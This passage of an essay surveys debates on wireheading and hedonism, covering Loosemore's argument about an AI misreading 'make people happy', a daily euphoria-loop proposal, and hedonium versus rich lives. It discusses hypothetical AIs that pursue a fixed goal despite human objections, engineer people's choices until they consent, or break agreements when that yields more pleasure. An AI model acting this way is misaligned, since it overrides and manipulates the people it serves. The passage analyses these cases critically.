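Loosemore attributed the drip scenario to a picture of AI in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximizes a number. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Its motives would come from all the constraints together, so no single badly written goal could determine its behaviour. He noted that nobody had built a machine of the first kind with human-level abilities, while about seven billion humans were already examples of the second.

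Rob Bensinger, who shared Yudkowsky's concerns, had already answered the general idea in 2013. He made the same point Muehlhauser had made to Hibbard, that a machine may know what people meant and still pursue the goal its programmers first gave it.

Loosemore replied that this missed his point, which was that a machine so incoherent about happiness would be incoherent elsewhere too, and therefore easy to stop. He wasn't claiming that a machine clever enough to understand its instructions would obey them. A LessWrong reader then pointed out what seems to be the real disagreement. The machine doesn't need to think its logic infallible, because its goal isn't a belief and so can't be mistaken in the same way. The errors in step 3 are all errors about facts. If the goal is literally to raise dopamine, a billion protests give the machine no evidence about whether dopamine has gone up.

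The protests would matter if the machine had to work out what its goal meant. Suppose it initially assigns an 80 per cent probability to its instruction to make people happy referring to pleasant stimulation, and 20 per cent to it referring to a life people would approve of. It also assigns a 10 per cent probability to people objecting to the drip if the first meaning is right, and 95 per cent if the second is. Once people do object, the probability of the first meaning falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.19), or about 30 per cent. A machine like this would behave much as Loosemore expected. His argument therefore works for designs that treat human wishes as evidence about the goal, but not for those that fix the goal in advance.

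Kaj Sotala, who had argued against wireheading on LessWrong in 2010, wrote in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) that after long discussions he had finally understood the point of Loosemore's paper and thought it important. Loosemore became more cautious. His 2014 abstract predicted that an unstable AI would detect the contradiction in its design and "make itself safe". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, his version for LessWrong, he said only that it would make itself more stable and "(probably) safer".

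Developments in AI have since favoured part of Loosemore's case. A commenter on the old discussion pointed to constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes its own answers according to written principles and its developers train it on the improved versions. A machine's understanding of ethical language can therefore help shape its motives, an idea that some of his opponents had made sound like magic. Another commenter noted that language models have no hand-written utility function, so Bensinger's warning doesn't apply to them directly. Neither point shows that the resulting motives are the ones the developers wanted.

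In 2010, denisbider had already proposed almost exactly what Loosemore thought only a lunatic would suggest, and had calmly defended it against dozens of objections. If denisbider had designed the AI and it had asked whether he really meant permanent bliss for everyone, he would have said yes. Loosemore's safeguard catches an AI that has misunderstood its designers, but it wouldn't prevent this outcome if the designers were hedonists.

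Consent might be a better safeguard. Loosemore agreed that Buddhist monks who asked an AI for something like the drip should be free to have it. An opponent answered that a clever enough AI could get everyone else to ask without violence, by arranging their choices until they wanted what the monks wanted. Loosemore dismissed this as guesswork. Neither said how to tell a choice that an AI had engineered from one it had only informed, a problem that had also troubled Sotala.

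### A daily cycle of euphoria

The most detailed practical plan for permanent happiness after Pearce's is the 2016 essay *Wireheading Done Right*. It comes from the circle around the Qualia Research Institute, a small organization that looks for a mathematical theory of how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The essay uses "wirehead" for anyone who has changed their reward system to be happy all the time, with or without a wire. It argues that people dismiss the idea too quickly, partly because rejecting hedonism makes them look sophisticated.

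The plan distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. People get *fast* euphoria from stimulants, exercise or expecting something great to happen soon. *Slow* euphoria comes from opioids, a massage or hugging a loved one. *Spiritual* euphoria concerns how a person sees the whole of life, and people seek it through philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs.

The first two kinds restate a map that psychologists already used, which places a mood by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how energetic it is). Rotating the map by 45 degrees gives the new scales. If *v* is valence and *a* is arousal, both measured from neutral, then

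fast = (*v* + *a*)/√2 and slow = (*v* − *a*)/√2

Someone who has just won a race might be at *v* = 3 and *a* = 3, which gives 4.2 for fast and 0 for slow. Someone in a warm bath might be at *v* = 3 and *a* = −3, which gives 0 for fast and 4.2 for slow. The author prefers the rotated scales because these two people are equally pleased but will behave very differently.

The essay takes its model of the hedonic set-point from the psychologists Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove, who call the set-point a person's home base. In the model's simplest form, the expected mood after *t* days is μ + (*m* − μ)e^(−θ*t*), where *m* is the mood now, μ is the home base and θ is the speed of return. If a person's home base is 5, θ is 0.5 and good news lifts them to 9, their expected mood is about 7.4 a day later, 6.5 after two days and 5.1 after a week. Only a change in μ would last, so the essay, like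 Pearce, proposes altering the brain.

Each dose of a drug also does less than the last, and withdrawal brings on the opposite feeling, so too much calm leads to anxiety and too much elation to depression. The simple formula includes neither effect, and a mood that follows it returns to the home base without falling below it.

The author thinks electrodes avoid both problems but create another. A person stuck in one kind of euphoria loses interest in everything else. Fast euphoria is especially dangerous because it strengthens whatever the person is doing at the time. It also shrinks their sense of self to the present moment. Someone who normally saves for retirement may, on methamphetamine, be unable to care about anything beyond the next few hours.

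The proposed solution is to link the three euphorias in a loop. Engineers would change the brain so that enjoying one kind temporarily dulled it and made the next kind easier to reach. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast, over about 24 hours. In the essay's example, two people named Leona and Link work with enormous zest in the morning, have strange and creative visions in the afternoon, and relax at night in a state as pleasant as heroin but without the harm. They never feel bad or want to stay in one state for too long.

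The case for this plan gets weaker at each step. People's repeated reports of their moods are reasonably good evidence for the home-base model, in which moods return to a personal level. The three-part scheme comes from the author's own study of how people describe the effects of drugs. The author also studied hundreds of thousands of users of a social network who chose their current mood from 176 words. Some moods, such as "hopeful" and "relieved", seemed to be stepping stones, often coming between depressive moods and happy ones. People who called themselves "blessed" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods for longer than the model would predict. But users decided when to post, and the data show only which moods follow which, not whether making someone feel blessed would keep them happy or whether anyone could rewire the order.

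There is no evidence for the loop itself, since no experiment has linked one euphoria to another in this way. According to the essay, the work would take billions of dollars and possibly centuries. The essay also repeats the claim that bliss from electrodes doesn't fade, but Olds's rats with electrodes in the septal area did reach a limit, and the electrodes may have produced craving more than bliss.

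Even if the loop worked, it would weaken the link between mood and events that Pearce's gradients of bliss preserve. Leona's mood depends mainly on which euphoria she has just had. If her friend died at breakfast, she would still feel zest that morning under the plan. The essay requires her beliefs to be accurate, so she would know about the death, but it doesn't explain how the death would affect her feelings. But the loop avoids the familiar picture of a wirehead lying still, and it includes some of the variety that Yudkowsky wanted when he defended boredom.

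The essay's answer to competition is more original. In 2012 a commenter on Kaufman's post predicted that societies that lost their talent to wireheading would give way to those that didn't. The essay's author calls the likely winners *pure replicators*, intelligent beings that care about surviving and multiplying and are indifferent to how anyone feels. The author thinks happy people can resist them only by being economically useful, so Leona and Link would explore new states of consciousness and sell what they find. But the author also hopes that everyone will have access to every state anyone discovers, and a discovery that everybody can have free is hard to sell. The author admits that a world of pure replicators wouldn't buy it at any price.

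### The most pleasure, or happy lives?

Many people who care mainly about the very long-term future have talked about filling the universe with happy lives. In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, argued that this is a different aim from maximizing pleasure, although the two go together today because only living creatures feel anything.

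Advanced technology would separate them. Suppose the greatest pleasure for the least computing power comes from simulating a man from just before he proposes until his girlfriend says yes. A pleasure-maximizer would run that moment over and over, and would have no reason to simulate how the couple met. It might also simulate people without company. In an online game, 100 players who never meet need one connection each to the server. If all 100 are together and each must also keep track of every other player, that adds 4,950 links between pairs. Simulating 100 hermits on separate islands could likewise take much less computing power than simulating a village, so a pleasure-maximizer might prefer hermits even if each were slightly less happy.

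One reply is that pleasure might require something like a human life, in which case maximizing pleasure would produce happy lives after all. The writer compared this to claiming that only gross domestic product (GDP) matters because it always rises with welfare. If you would stop caring about GDP whenever it failed to track welfare, then welfare was what you cared about. This is a good argument against people drawn to hedonism by the thought of many happy lives, but not against a hedonist who would still choose the loop.

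Several people defended hedonism in the comments or in other threads. One said that the most valuable experiences are probably rich ones, and that a mind's capacity for happiness may grow faster than the computing power it uses. He therefore hoped for a future of interconnected, growing minds. His assumption about computing power matters a great deal. Suppose a mind with computing power *c* can have *c*^*k* units of happiness, and we have 10,000 units of computing power to share out.

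- If *k* = 0.5, one giant mind has 100 units of happiness, while 10,000 tiny minds have 10,000 between them.
- If *k* = 1.5, the giant mind has 1,000,000 units, while the tiny minds still have 10,000.

Nobody knows what *k* is, or whether happiness follows any such rule. Even the hopeful value of *k* doesn't favour a society of separate minds, since merging everyone into a single mind would produce more happiness.

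Other defenders accepted the strange results. When asked whether people do better with real friends or with convincing imitations in separate experience machines, one hedonist answered that it depends on which produces happiness more efficiently. Another called a wave of utilitronium the best possible outcome, and noted that many hedonists think the boundaries between people are an illusion. This answers the objection that orgasmium "wouldn't be me", but only for people who agree that those boundaries are an illusion.

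A more philosophical defence starts from preferences that seem irrational. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. Since this preference gives no one a reason to let him suffer, hedonists conclude that only the feeling matters. But the man's preference is odd because it depends on an arbitrary day. Wanting one's friends to be real isn't arbitrary in that way, and Parfit's example gives no reason to ignore it.

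A meditator described a different difficulty. He had learned to enter states of intense pleasure at will, but after about ten minutes they became boring without becoming less intense. He often left them to do something less pleasant, which made him wonder what hedonists mean by "pleasure". A hedonist could reply, as Pearce did, that boredom is itself unpleasant and could be engineered away. That would require changing what the meditator wants as well as what he feels.

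Hedonists also faced an older objection to copying a single perfect moment. A critic who had heard Kaufman defend wireheading in person argued that a simulation running in a closed loop, with no input or output, is equivalent to a program that does nothing, so the AI could reach its goal by switching itself off. A reader replied that this refutes only the view that consciousness consists of inputs and outputs. If consciousness depends on the computation inside, or on what the particles are doing, the loop may be conscious. The critic also argued that the most intense joy ever felt might be a murderer's, and that copying it a trillion times would multiply the joy while counting the victims' suffering only once. His arithmetic is right, but an AI that could design any experience would not need to copy the murderer's.

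### Dividing the universe

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Fin Moorhouse argued in a series of essays for the research group Forethought that few possible futures come close to the best one. They reasoned that a civilization could do almost everything right and still lose most of the available value through one moral mistake. They also asked whether groups with different values could each get most of what they want by trading.

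Hedonium illustrates the problem: hedonists would say that a galaxy of flourishing human societies wastes nearly all its resources, while their critics would say that a galaxy of hedonium is wasted. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and that a galaxy of hedonium yields 1,000 units of pleasure while a galaxy of rich human lives yields 1. The table shows how each party values four ways of dividing the galaxies, as a share of the best outcome it could get. The first critic values every additional galaxy of rich lives equally. The second is fully satisfied with ten such galaxies and doesn't mind what happens in the others.

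| How the galaxies are used | Hedonist | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All rich lives | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 of rich lives, 90 of hedonium | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The hedonist and the second critic can both do very well under the last division, while the hedonist and the first critic can only compromise. Whether a near-best future would be mostly engineered pleasure therefore depends partly on whether anything besides pleasure keeps gaining value as it spreads through the universe, a question Wei Dai raised in 2010. It also matters whether a critic thinks hedonium is worse than empty space, since every galaxy given to the hedonist would then be a loss for that critic.

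A division of the galaxies would work only if people kept to it. The hedonist who hoped for interconnected minds said he had doubts about his own theory, saw himself as working with everyone else who cared about the long-term future, and wouldn't impose an outcome they rejected even if he became certain of the theory. The philosopher Richard Chappell thought most hedonists in the movement were like this, so people could worry about hedonistic utilitarianism without worrying much about those who hold it. The writer who had started the discussion accepted that it was an open question how many of them would act on the theory's strangest conclusions. A machine with total pleasure as its fixed and only goal would keep to the division only while doing so produced more pleasure than breaking it.
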